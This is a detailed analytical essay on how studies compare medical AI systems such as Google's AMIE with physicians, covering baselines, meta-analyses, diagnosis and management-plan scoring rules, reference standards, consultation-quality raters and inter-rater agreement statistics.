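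The ban on advice suits software better than physicians, who are used to explaining as they go. If a patient with chest pain asks whether it could be her heart, a physician will normally tell her, and her reaction may reveal something new. In this study, the physician had to leave the answer for a colleague to give later. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't reproduce existing practice and "likely underestimates clinicians' capabilities".

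The result is useful to a clinic that has already decided to separate the interview from the decision and wants to know who should do the interviewing. A clinic still deciding whether to make that change needs a baseline of physicians conducting whole consultations in their usual way. The study offers only an indirect comparison with that baseline. Physicians reviewed g-AMIE's work in less time than whole consultations had taken in earlier research, but that research involved different physicians on a different occasion.

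### The pooled evidence

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies, in which the AI models were right 52.1% of the time on average. How the models compared with physicians depended on which physicians were the baseline, even though pooling many studies should even out the peculiarities of any one group.

| Compared with | Physicians' lead over AI | 95% confidence interval |
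|---|---|---|
| All physicians | 9.9 points | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 points | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 points | 4.4 to 27.1 |

Only the experts' lead was statistically significant. In the first row, the interval runs from a small lead for AI to a 22-point lead for physicians, so the studies could have missed a large difference and do not show that AI is as good as physicians. The estimate in the second row is even less precise.

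Takita and colleagues judged 76% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, mostly because the test sets were small or because nobody outside the developer could check whether the cases had been in a model's training data. Pooling doesn't remove a fault that most studies share. If physicians generally worked without references, the pooled average would understate their performance no matter how many studies it included.

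Shan and colleagues reviewed 30 comparisons, covering 19 models and 4,762 cases, and also concluded that the models fell short of clinicians. The best model's accuracy on the main diagnosis ranged from 25% in one study to 97.8% in another. That range is so wide that an average would be of little use for predicting accuracy in any particular clinic, and the choice of cases probably affects the results more than anything the studies have in common.

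The AI models in both reviews are also out of date. Takita and colleagues included studies published up to June 2024, and the models that appeared most often were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Testing a model and publishing the result takes months, and collecting the papers for a review takes months more, so a meta-analysis in this field describes models that are at least a generation old by the time it appears. Scores can rise considerably in that time. In Microsoft's preprint, GPT-4o scored 49.3% and o3, released about a year later, scored 78.6% on the same 304 cases with the same simple prompt.

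The 15.8-point lead is therefore not good evidence that experts still outperform AI. The difference between the last two rows is probably less out of date, because it concerns the physicians rather than the models. A model that matches trainees may still perform well below specialists, so a headline that mentions only "doctors" omits which group the model was compared with.

### Physicians who use AI

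Nori and colleagues note that physicians in practice can consult "even off-the-shelf" language models. Such use is becoming routine. DoNews reports that in September 2026, OpenAI announced that hospitals could connect patient records from Epic, a major records system, to ChatGPT for Healthcare. Physicians working without AI may soon be a baseline that matches few real clinics.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) was the first well-known trial of physicians working with a language model, and its results were disappointing. It randomly assigned 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal references, and each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes. Graders marked the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74%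 without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

So access to a stronger diagnostician barely helped. This may be partly because the researchers wrote a careful prompt for GPT-4 when it worked alone, whereas the physicians had no training in how to use it. Physicians also benefit only from the corrections they accept, and they lose accuracy when they give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Suppose that in 100 cases the physician and the AI are both right in 50, only the AI is right in 30, only the physician is right in 10, and neither is right in the other 10. The physician alone scores 60 and the AI alone scores 80. If the physician accepts half of the AI's 30 corrections and abandons two of their own 10 correct answers, the pair scores 50 + 15 + 8 = 73. A physician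 who could always tell which of the two was right would score 90.

In Google's study of 302 cases, internists with AMIE's help listed the right diagnosis 51.7% of the time, more often than internists with ordinary resources but less often than AMIE alone.

Physicians have benefited more from help with decisions about care. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 92 physicians cases in which they had to decide what to do next. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those with ordinary references (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), but they also spent longer on each case, which may explain some of the benefit. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it.

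These trials are more useful for a clinic's decision than a direct comparison of AI with doctors, because the clinic will probably keep its doctors. The clinic needs to know how much the AI adds when physicians already have their usual references. A claim that AI could replace physicians needs a harder comparison, with physicians who have the same AI and have learned to use it. In the trials with GPT-4, physicians using the AI would not have been hard for the AI alone to match. But those physicians were new to the tool and worked from written cases, so they could not add findings from an examination or a second visit.

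### When there is no physician

All of these baselines are better than the care some patients can get. Nori and colleagues suggest that their results may matter most for clinicians in remote and under-resourced places. In Сизов's article, Dominic King of Microsoft AI says more broadly that the biggest problem in providing care is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply.

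When the nearest doctor is a day's journey away, an AI should be compared with what the patient would otherwise do rather than with a GP who has a textbook. The patient might wait, ask a pharmacist, search the internet or see a health worker with less training than a physician, such as the clinical officers who staff many Kenyan clinics. An AI that is clearly worse than a good GP could still help these patients a great deal.

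A high score against physicians doesn't guarantee that a model would help where there is no doctor. MAI-DxO got its results by ordering scans, biopsies and specialised blood tests, which are unlikely to be available in such places. It also questioned a Gatekeeper that had access to the whole case and answered in clinical language. In the Oxford study, members of the public chose the right level of care no more often with a chatbot than with their usual sources.

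The consequences of errors also depend on how far patients live from a clinic. Unnecessary advice to see a doctor may waste an afternoon for someone in a city, but someone a day's journey away can lose two days' wages and the bus fare. After making that trip for nothing, a patient may not go the next time.

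## How diagnoses and management plans are scored

Maria Lopez, the invented patient in Google's video study, has gastritis and has been taking ibuprofen almost every day. Suppose a GP writes down only "peptic ulcer", an open sore in the lining of the stomach or upper gut. Ibuprofen can cause that too, and treatment would start in much the same way, with Maria stopping the ibuprofen and taking a drug that reduces stomach acid. The scoring rule determines whether the GP gets a point for this answer.

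### When an answer counts as correct

| Rule | Score for "peptic ulcer" when the reference standard is gastritis |
|---|---|
| Exact match | Wrong |
| Close match | Right, if the rater thinks the two conditions are close enough |
| Accepted alternatives | Right, if the author of the case put peptic ulcer on the list |
| Bond/Graber scale | Probably 4 or 3 out of 5 |

William Bond, Mark Graber and colleagues published the scale in 2012 to test an earlier generation of diagnostic software. A differential diagnosis scores 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis, 4 for something very close, and 3 for something closely related that might have helped. It scores 2 for something related but unlikely to help and 0 if nothing on it is close, with no score of 1 in between.

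The scale gives partial credit, but its averages are hard to interpret. An AI that scores 5 on half the cases and 0 on the rest averages 2.5, the same as one that scores 3 on half and 2 on the rest and never names the right disease. Researchers can instead report the share of lists that score at least 4, though the result depends partly on the cut-off.

The case writer can list the accepted alternative diagnoses before anyone has answered, which makes it harder to favour one side. But the writer may list a condition because a doctor should consider it, even though it would be a poor final answer. In the first AMIE study, biliary disease was an accepted alternative for Patricia Wilson's chest pain. If any accepted alternative counts as correct, a differential diagnosis that named only biliary disease would be scored as correct, although she probably had a heart problem.

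Requiring diagnoses to match exactly favours whoever uses textbook wording. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient for whom a physician wrote "viral infection" and an AI wrote "viral pharyngitis", a sore throat caused by a virus. Both planned the same treatment, but an automatic judge counted the diagnoses as different. A looser rule, though, can reward an answer too vague to act on.

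In AMIE's first study, Tu and colleagues scored the diagnosis lists against the single correct diagnosis and against the accepted alternatives, and also varied how close a match had to be. AMIE did better than the primary care physicians under every scoring rule.

### Long lists

In that study, AMIE listed ten possible diagnoses per patient and the physicians listed an average of 5.36, so AMIE had more chances to be right when scored on top-10 accuracy.

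Suppose an AI and a physician are equally good at ranking diagnoses. Each puts the correct diagnosis first in 50% of cases, second or third in 20%, and fourth or fifth in 9%. The physician always lists five conditions and the AI lists ten, and the AI's last five include the correct diagnosis in another 9% of cases.

| | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50% | 70% | 79% | 88% |
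| Physician | 50% | 70% | 79% | 79% |

The AI leads by 9 points at k = 10 only because it listed more diagnoses. List length makes no difference at k = 1, so longer lists cannot explain the lead that specialists' judgments gave AMIE there.

One remedy is to cut the longer list to the length of the shorter one. Asking everyone for ten diagnoses also makes the lengths equal, but it forces a physician who is confident after three to add seven they don't believe in.

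Researchers can also deduct something for each wrong entry. If a list earns 1 point for containing the right diagnosis and loses c points for each wrong one, the average scores in the example are:

AI: 0.88 − c × 9.12

physician: 0.79 − c × 4.21

With a penalty of c = 0.05, the physician scores higher, 0.58 to 0.42. The two tie when c is about 0.018, so even a small penalty reverses the result. The right penalty depends on how much a wrong entry would harm the patient.

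A third option is to have both the models and the doctors give each diagnosis a probability. The Brier score then squares the difference between each probability and the truth (1 for the right diagnosis, 0 for the others) and adds up the results, so lower is better. Suppose a doctor gives Lopez a 60% chance of gastritis, 20% of an ulcer, 10% of gallstones and 10% of acid reflux. If Lopez has gastritis, the doctor scores 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.22. Someone who lists ten conditions at 10% each, including gastritis, scores 0.90.

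Probabilities also let researchers check calibration, that is, whether diagnoses given a 60% chance are right about 60% of the time. Calibration matters to a GP deciding whether to treat now or test first. Physicians rarely put percentages on their diagnoses, though, so they would need practice for the comparison to be fair.

### The same answers with a different scorer

Tu and colleagues had the diagnoses in the first AMIE study scored twice, by specialists and by a language model. These are the P values for AMIE's lead over the physicians, after correction for multiple comparisons:

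| | Specialists | Automatic scorer |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.0017 | 0.14 |
| k = 2 | 0.0002 | 0.07 |
| k = 3 | 0.0002 | 0.06 |
| k = 4 | 0.0002 | 0.03 |
| k = 10 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

Only the specialists found a significant lead at k = 1, 2 and 3. List length did not affect these comparisons because every physician listed at least three conditions.

Tu and colleagues say that the two methods showed similar trends and differed only marginally in accuracy. Even so, the methods could give very different P values. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the cases in which exactly one side is right. Suppose AMIE alone was right in 40 of the 159 scenarios and the physician alone in 17. The test then gives z = (40 − 17) / √(40 + 17) = 3.0, or a P value of about 0.002. If another scorer's verdicts changed those counts to 34 and 23, z would fall to 1.5 and P would rise to about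 0.15. The scorers would need to disagree on only 12 of their 318 verdicts to produce that change, provided that every disagreement went against AMIE.

It is hard to say whether the specialists or the model scored more accurately. The specialists knew more medicine than a model based on PaLM 2, and a majority of three decided each case, which reduces random error. But they had also read the conversations, and may have scored "close" answers more generously when they came from whichever side had impressed them. New specialists could settle this by scoring only the lists, in random order. Until then, the specialists' result is the better evidence of a top-1 lead, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

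An automatic scorer can also favour AI-written plans. While designing a later version of AMIE, Google's team had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare AI-written management plans with the reference plans that came with the cases. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that Gemini rated the AI's plans above the reference plans 75% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the method that produced them. The team attributed this to a known bias of AI raters towards AI-written text, and used the scores only to compare versions of its own system.

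### Reference standards for real patients

Whoever writes an invented case decides what the patient has, but researchers have to find out what a real patient has, usually from one of four sources.

Later test results are the most convincing evidence of whether a diagnosis was correct. A throat culture can show whether a patient has strep, and a biopsy can show whether a lump is cancer. But doctors order these tests mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease, so cases that no one suspected go undiscovered. Much of what GPs see, such as tension headaches, has no confirming test.

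Researchers can also ask specialists to diagnose the patient from the record. This gives an independent opinion, but the specialists can't interview the patient, so any question the treating doctor forgot to ask remains unanswered.

In a chart review, reviewers check the original diagnosis against the patient's medical record from the weeks after the visit, as researchers did in Google's clinic study of AMIE. If a patient diagnosed with a muscle strain turns out to have shingles, they will probably come back, and the record will show it. But if a patient recovers at home or goes to another clinic, the record may show nothing further, and the original diagnosis then stands whether or not it was right.

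The easiest reference diagnosis to obtain is the treating physician's own, which exists for almost every visit. If researchers use it as the answer key, the physician automatically scores 100% and the AI can at best tie. The AI also loses a point whenever it is right and the physician is wrong, and gains one when it makes the same mistake as the physician.

Agreement with physicians is therefore weak evidence about which side is better. Suppose an AI agrees with physicians in 81 of 100 cases, and the physicians are right in 90. The AI could be right in anywhere from 71 to 91 cases. It would be right in 71 if the physicians were right in all 19 disagreements, and in 91 if both sides were right whenever they agreed and the AI was right in the 10 disagreements that the physicians got wrong.

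### Doctronic's 500 visits

Doctronic is an American telehealth company whose AI interviews patients by text chat. The company conducted the study by Hayat and colleagues, all of whom own part of it. The study covers 500 consecutive urgent care visits from the first week of March 2025. Patients first chatted with the AI, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. They then had a video visit with a clinician, who was either a physician or another qualified practitioner. GPT-4 compared the AI's note with the clinician's.

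The AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and at least one of its top four diagnoses matched in 95.4%. GPT-4 judged the treatment plans compatible in 99.2%. Hayat and colleagues conclude in the abstract that the AI matched practising clinicians and in some cases exceeded them, but they write in the limitations that "the findings show agreement, not accuracy".

Even the agreement may be inflated, because the clinicians received the AI's note before they met the patient. A clinician who reads "acute sinusitis" first may look only for signs of sinusitis. In the sample notes, clinicians repeatedly wrote "See intake" instead of a history, presumably referring to the AI's interview. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and recommend testing clinicians who have not seen the AI's note.

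The claim that the AI sometimes outperformed the clinicians comes from a second step, in which a physician reviewed 97 visits where GPT-4 had found that the main diagnoses differed (although an 81% match rate would leave only 95).

| Reviewer's verdict | Visits |
|---|---|
| AI's note better | 35 |
| Clinician's note better | 9 |
| Same diagnosis in different words | 36 |
| Impossible to say | 17 |

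This step could at least find cases in which the AI was right and the clinician was wrong. But it relied on one reviewer, who could tell which notes came from the AI. The reviewer also had no follow-up information, so "better" means better reasoned on paper. Nobody reviewed the roughly 400 matching visits this way, so if the clinician repeated a mistake by the AI, it would count as a success.

The 36 differently worded diagnoses show that GPT-4 was sometimes too strict. Counting them as matches raises agreement on the main diagnosis to about 88%. GPT-4's verdicts on treatment were also odd. For a patient with a sore throat, the AI's first diagnosis was a viral infection, and it recommended a strep test, with amoxicillin only if the test was positive. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and decided to treat for strep straight away. GPT-4 called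 these plans compatible, although the clinician's plan started antibiotics immediately and the AI's waited for a test result. For another patient, who had trouble swallowing, both plans included an endoscopy and regular use of an acid-reducing drug, but GPT-4 called them incompatible.

An AI can also disagree with the clinician without having reasoned badly. In the sore throat case, the clinician had a fact that is missing from the AI's note, either because the AI didn't ask or because the patient didn't think to mention it.

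Doctronic's own article about the study, *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* (2025), makes stronger claims than the paper. It describes the 81% as "primary diagnosis accuracy" for "exact matches", although GPT-4's instructions allowed for synonyms. It also says that the evaluators did not know which notes came from which source, but Hayat and colleagues write that blinding the physician reviewer "proved impractical".

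Researchers can avoid much of this by judging both sides against the same standard. Zeltzer and colleagues did so for 461 visits to an online urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. Epocrates' *AI excels in virtual urgent care decision support* (2025) reports that the AI's recommendations agreed with the physicians' in 56.8% of visits. Raters judged the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' in 67.1%. If the researchers had used the physicians' decisions as the answer key, the AI would have scored 56.8% and appeared much worse than the physicians. The system was not an LLM, according to Hayat and colleagues, so the result is more useful as an example of scoring than as evidence about current models.

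### Scoring a management plan

A management plan rarely has one correct version, because good physicians can make different decisions about the same patient. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, give this as the main reason researchers have tested management much less than diagnosis. Their study, which Nature published in June 2026, is the most thorough comparison so far of an AI's plans with those of primary care physicians.

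Each of the 100 invented patients had three text consultations with AMIE and three with one of 21 physicians from Canada and India. The same actor played the patient each time and reported new symptoms, test results or reactions to treatment at the later visits. Each case had a reference plan for every visit. After each visit, AMIE or the physician wrote a plan, and specialists rated it on 15 measures.

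The table shows how often the plans got a favourable rating in the preprint, with AMIE's figure first.

| Measure | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments precise enough | 94% / 67% | 90% / 70% | 91% / 70% |
| Tests precise enough | 91% / 91% | 99% / 84% | 100% / 88% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 89% / 75% | 91% / 76% | 93% / 81% |
| Treatments cite a guideline | 98% / 86% | 100% / 87% | 100% / 88% |

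Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the tie. The specialists also rated AMIE's whole plan as appropriate more often than the physicians' at the first visit (88% to 74%), but found no significant difference at later visits. Palepu and colleagues call AMIE "non-inferior" overall, but, as in the first AMIE study, they describe tests for a difference between AMIE and the physicians and give no non-inferiority margin.

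In the preprint, ten specialists rated the management plans. The Nature version, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, lists 30 specialists, with three judging each case. Its abstract reports the same overall findings as the preprint.

At least one of the preprint's numbers must be wrong. It reports scores of 100% for AMIE and 98% for the physicians on appropriate follow-up at the first visit, with P < 0.001. With 100 patients, a two-point gap means the ratings differed in only two cases, which gives a P value of 0.5 in an exact test. In the peer review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, one referee asked how the team had calculated these same figures.

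AMIE's clearest advantage was the precision of its plans, but the value of that precision depends on how a clinic works. A plan that names the drug and dose is better than "start an acid reducer," which is too vague for a pharmacist. But the physicians had to type their plans after every visit, and some may have left out a dose they knew. In a clinic, prescribing software would prompt them for it.

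Adding tests can also make a plan look better, so the specialists rated whether each plan avoided inappropriate ones. The physicians did slightly better than AMIE at the second visit (83% to 79%) and the third (86% to 83%), but neither difference was significant. This kind of check also matters for MIRA, an AI agent that works inside electronic health records, whose study Nature published alongside the AMIE paper. MIRA diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians, but it ordered roughly twice as many blood tests, as Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026).

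### Are the guidelines a fair answer key?

Every scenario was based on two pieces of British clinical guidance, one from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and one from BMJ Best Practice. The reference plans followed that guidance, and six of the 15 measures were about using it. An obvious objection is that the test is circular, because AMIE could search the same guidance while planning.

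But doctors are supposed to follow guidelines, which summarise the evidence on what helps patients, so a system that finds and applies the right one is doing something useful. The physicians could also search the same 627 documents and had instructions from the team to use them.

That is a good defence of measuring guideline use, and it makes the test less circular than it first seems, but the conditions were still unequal. AMIE read about six full documents for each plan, each typically 30 to 50 pages long, and no physician can read 200 pages during a chat. AI would have this advantage in a clinic too, where doctors don't have time to read the documents either. But it means the guideline scores partly measure reading speed. A physician who already knows what to do may also see no need to find a document to cite.

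The choice of British guidance is harder to defend. One referee asked whether physicians from India and Canada would have done better with their own countries' guidelines. Recommendations can differ between countries for good reasons, such as drug availability and local drug resistance, so a physician in India who followed sound local practice could lose marks for departing from British guidance.

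A plan can also cite a guideline without following it. The team published a sample plan by AMIE for an invented patient with headaches and a suspected phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour that releases stress hormones. The plan cited the BMJ guidance on the disease several times, but a referee who compared the two found that AMIE had left out genetic testing and had not considered whether the patient's blood pressure was dangerously high at that moment. The published supplement now acknowledges both omissions. A measure based only on whether a plan cites a guideline would miss such mistakes. This was one example from outside the 100 test cases, so it can't show how often AMIE made them.

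Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre told Science Media Centre Spain that AMIE's "orthodoxy" may or may not be an advantage with real patients, who often need flexibility. The study tested this to some extent by presenting each condition in two scenarios, one of them harder because the patient gave inconsistent information, had several illnesses, or both. For example, if a patient has both arthritis and kidney disease, following the arthritis guideline alone could harm the kidneys.

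The circularity objection applies mainly to AMIE's lead on the guideline measures. It applies less to the specialists' overall judgement that AMIE's plans were at least as appropriate as the physicians', although specialists who saw the reference plans and citations may have favoured orthodox plans there too.

The referee who found the omissions also read two sample cases in full and was worried about the physicians' performance. In one case, about rheumatoid arthritis, the physician jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. The referee showed the conversation to other doctors, who were also concerned. The physician in the other case behaved much more like a normal doctor. Two cases are too few to judge 21 physicians, and the referee asked for the rest. The team eventually agreed to release all 120 scenarios, including 20 used only for development.

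### What AMIE's extra parts added

To build this version of AMIE, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Flash further medical training, added several steps of reasoning before each reply, and connected it to a second component that read the guidelines and wrote the plans. Another referee asked how much of this was necessary, so Google's team reran all 100 cases with different combinations of these parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model, simulated the patients and rated the results.

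| Share of visits rated favourably | Gemini 1.5 Flash alone | AMIE as tested | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash with AMIE's extra components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate | 77.7% | 72.3% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct or close | 87.7% | 91.7% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Asked about family history | 64.3% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Monitored and adjusted the plan | 67.0% | 73.0% | 91.3% | 96.3% |

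The newer model did better with a simple prompt than AMIE did with all its parts. Adding the reasoning steps and the planning component to the newer model changed most scores very little. The score for appropriate plans fell by 1.3 points, or four of 300 visits. Some scores rose, such as the one for monitoring and adjusting the plan, which gained five points. After seeing these results, the referee asked, "Is AMIE already supplanted simply by newer versions of the base LLM?"

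Results on RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions about drugs, support the same conclusion. When both could look up drug information, AMIE scored 65.3% and primary care physicians scored 57.0%. On the American half of the test, a version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.3%, compared with 74.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and 76.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5. AMIE had to find the right drug label itself, while the other models received it with the question. Its search component was therefore useful, but it didn't make AMIE's answers noticeably better than those of a general model that already had the label.

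Gemini 1.5 Flash drafted the RxQA questions, and the team kept only those that the model answered correctly with the drug label and incorrectly without it. That could favour a system built on the same model in the open-book version of the test. Cheng-Kuang Wu, a referee who signed the reviews, raised this possibility. Wu accepted the team's reply that pharmacists had revised the questions and chosen the correct answers themselves, and that competitors' models did just as well as Google's.

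The claim that AMIE's extra parts add little to a newer model is therefore right for most of what the team measured, with two reservations. First, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated its own work in the last two columns of the table and may have been too generous. This could exaggerate its lead over the older model, but it matters less when comparing those two columns, since the same model wrote both sets of plans. Second, the team left guideline use out of the simulation because the automatic rater was not set up to check it. The planning component's main purpose was to read guidelines, so it is unknown whether a newer model without that component would use them as well as AMIE does.

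## Who judges the quality of the consultation

Consultation quality, unlike a diagnosis, can't be checked against an answer key, so researchers ask people, and increasingly language models, to rate it. They usually rate how well the doctor takes the history, explains the problem, shows empathy, shares decisions and advises the patient when to return. In the first AMIE study, AMIE was rated higher than the primary care physicians on 30 of the 32 criteria scored by specialists and 25 of the 26 scored by patient-actors. How much these results show about consultation quality depends on where the criteria came from, who did the rating and what else could have influenced the scores.

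### Where the questions come from

Tu and colleagues took most of their questions from three sources, all written with ordinary consultations in mind.

| Source | Sample item | Raters in the AMIE study | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Medical Council Patient Questionnaire (GMCPQ) | "Making you feel at ease", from poor to very good | Patient-actors | Feedback from real patients to their own doctor |
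| Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills (PACES) | How well the doctor elicited the family history, from 1 to 5 | Specialists, plus actors on four items | Passing or failing trainee hospital doctors |
| Patient-Centered Communication Best Practice (PCCBP) | "Show interest in the patient as a person", yes or no | Specialists on six broad scales, actors on a checklist | A summary of research for medical teachers |

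The General Medical Council licenses British doctors, who must show regularly that they are fit to practise. Patients fill in its *Patient questionnaire* straight after a visit, and the doctor uses the results to improve. Campbell, Hill and colleagues (2012), in *GMC Multi-Source Feedback Study*, tested it on 30,333 patients of 922 doctors. Patients gave similar answers two weeks later, which suggests that their ratings are stable, but fewer than 1% of the ratings were below satisfactory. Because nearly everyone chose "good" or "very good", one patient's ratings are little help in judging a doctor, and Campbell and colleagues estimated that a reliable score takes 34 questionnaires. Each physician in the AMIE study had about eight, which is too few to judge any single physician, though the comparison of AMIE with the whole group draws on all 159 scenarios.

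PACES is the practical part of the MRCP(UK) exam. Candidates spend 20 minutes at each of five stations, where two examiners watch the same encounter and mark it without conferring (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006, *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*). Google's team turned the exam's marking criteria into five-point scales. To get the top mark for taking a family history, a doctor must do it in a "thorough, systematic, fluent and professional manner".

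The third source, *"Best Practice" for Patient-Centered Communication* (King and Hoppe, 2013), is a review of research on how doctors talk to patients, not a test. It sorts the recommended behaviours into six functions, such as gathering information and responding to emotions. Tu and colleagues made each function into a scale.

It is unclear how well these rating scales work for a typed chat. PACES examiners are in the room, whereas AMIE's specialists read a transcript, where a rating for "fluent" may reflect little more than correct spelling. The actors had to judge whether the doctor was "honest and trustworthy" and would keep their information confidential. A short chat gives them almost no evidence for either judgement, and both AMIE and the physicians were instructed to hide whether they were human. Tu and colleagues refined their rating instructions until clinicians in the US, India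 and the UK rated sample conversations in similar ways. This shows that clinicians can use the scales consistently, but not that the scales measure good care. Tu and colleagues call their approach "pragmatic" and say that it needs further validation.

The choice of questions also gives some skills more weight than others. Five of the specialists' 32 points are about taking a history and five are about explaining. Safety-netting, the advice on what to watch for and when to return, has no point of its own, so a GP who was unusually good at it would gain little. It comes under the last of eight behaviours listed for making decisions, "Discuss follow-up and plan for unexpected outcomes", and partly under a separate yes-or-no question on whether the recommended follow-up was appropriate.

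### What each rater can see

| Rater | Sees | May lean towards |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-actor | The conversation as it happens, and the script | Politeness and clear writing |
| Real patient | The conversation, their own symptoms and what happens next | A doctor they already know |
| Specialist | The transcript, and often the answer key | Thoroughness, especially in their own field |
| Primary care physician | The transcript or recording | The habits of general practice |
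| Language model | Usually only the text | Long answers, and text like its own |

An actor playing a patient has no illness and loses nothing by following bad advice. Tu and colleagues accept that this matters for questions about the patient's state of mind, such as feeling at ease, but think it matters less for a question like the one about politeness. Their actors also had medical training, so jargon that would confuse most patients might not have bothered them.

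Real patients have a stake in the consultation, but factors other than its quality also affect their ratings. In Campbell and colleagues' data, the two strongest predictors of a good rating were that the visit was important to the patient and that the patient was seeing their usual doctor. Older patients also tended to give higher ratings, and patients who described themselves as non-white gave lower ratings on some questions. Neither of the two strongest predictors applies to actors. Using actors therefore removes a bias, but it also removes the trust a GP has built with a patient over the years, which is part of the care.

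The specialists in the AMIE study judged cases from their own field. One of the added scenarios involved a patient whose headaches came from lack of sleep and had already stopped. A neurologist might admire a consultation with a long list of neurological questions and a suggested brain scan, but a GP might consider it over-investigation and prefer the doctor who asked four questions and told the patient to come back if the headaches returned. The PACES scales favour the neurologist's view because they use the word "thorough" to describe the top rating.

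There are two reasons to doubt that this explains much of AMIE's lead. The specialists also rated AMIE higher on avoiding inappropriate tests and treatments. In the later video study by Nagda and colleagues, primary care physicians did the rating, and AMIE still scored higher. But their checklists gave credit for each thing done, so they may also have rewarded thoroughness.

Raters also differ in how strict they are. McManus and colleagues analysed 142,030 PACES marks and attributed 12% of the variation to examiners' strictness and 87% to differences between candidates. Communication may be harder to mark consistently. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites an OSCE of communication skills in which examiners' strictness accounted for 44% of the variation in scores and students' ability for 10.3%.

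The AMIE study handled differences in raters' strictness well. The same three specialists rated both consultations for each scenario, so a strict specialist lowered both scores. This design does not correct for a specialist who likes the way AMIE writes. That preference can also affect marks across the whole form through what *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* describes as the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the marks for separate skills.

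### How far raters agree

Inter-rater reliability is usually reported as kappa, which compares the raters' agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each decide whether the doctor explained the problem clearly in 100 consultations. Rater A says yes to 75, rater B says yes to 70, and they give the same answer in 75. If they had answered independently, both would have said yes in 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of cases and no in 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, so they would have agreed 60% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.38. *Inter- and intraobserver agreement of three classification systems for lateral clavicle fractures* sets out the usual scale, on which 0.38 is only "fair", values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher values are "almost perfect".

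Now take a second pair of raters who say yes to nearly everything.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 60 | 94 |
| Only A says yes | 15 | 3 |
| Only B says yes | 10 | 3 |
| Both say no | 15 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 75% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 60% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary (Cohen's) kappa | 0.38 | −0.03 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The second pair agree far more often, but their ordinary kappa is below zero because they never both rate the same consultation as unclear. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at 50% whenever there are two options, and the same pair score 0.88 on it.

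Tu and colleagues used Randolph's kappa to measure how closely the specialists agreed on whether AMIE was at least as good as the physician. The 32 values ranged from 0.51 to 0.91, and all but one indicated substantial agreement or better.

| Point | Randolph's kappa | Agreement it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive explanation | 0.91 | about 95% |
| Empathy | 0.89 | about 95% |
| Appropriate management plan | 0.69 | about 85% |
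| Appropriate decision on a video or in-person visit | 0.64 | 82% |
| Taking a medication history | 0.51 | about 76% |

Randolph's kappa was a reasonable choice because specialists seldom rated AMIE below the physician, and ordinary kappa can fall close to zero when ratings are that lopsided, even if raters nearly always agree. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, for example, raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, but kappa was 0.027. However, the second pair shows that Randolph's kappa can reach 0.88 even when raters fail to identify the same weak consultations. The high values for explanation and empathy may only mean that hardly any raters preferred the physician on those points.

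"At least as good" also includes ties. If one specialist gives AMIE 5 and the physician 3, another gives both 4 and a third gives both 2, all three count as agreeing, even though they disagree about how good the consultations were and whether AMIE's was better. The figures are good evidence that specialists rarely preferred the physicians, but weaker evidence that they agreed on the superiority reported in the paper's abstract.

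For the main results, Tu and colleagues took the median of the three ratings, or the majority on yes-or-no questions. This keeps one eccentric rater from skewing the result, but it also means that scores of 5, 5 and 1 count the same as 5, 5 and 5, even if the specialist who gave the 1 had noticed a dangerous omission.

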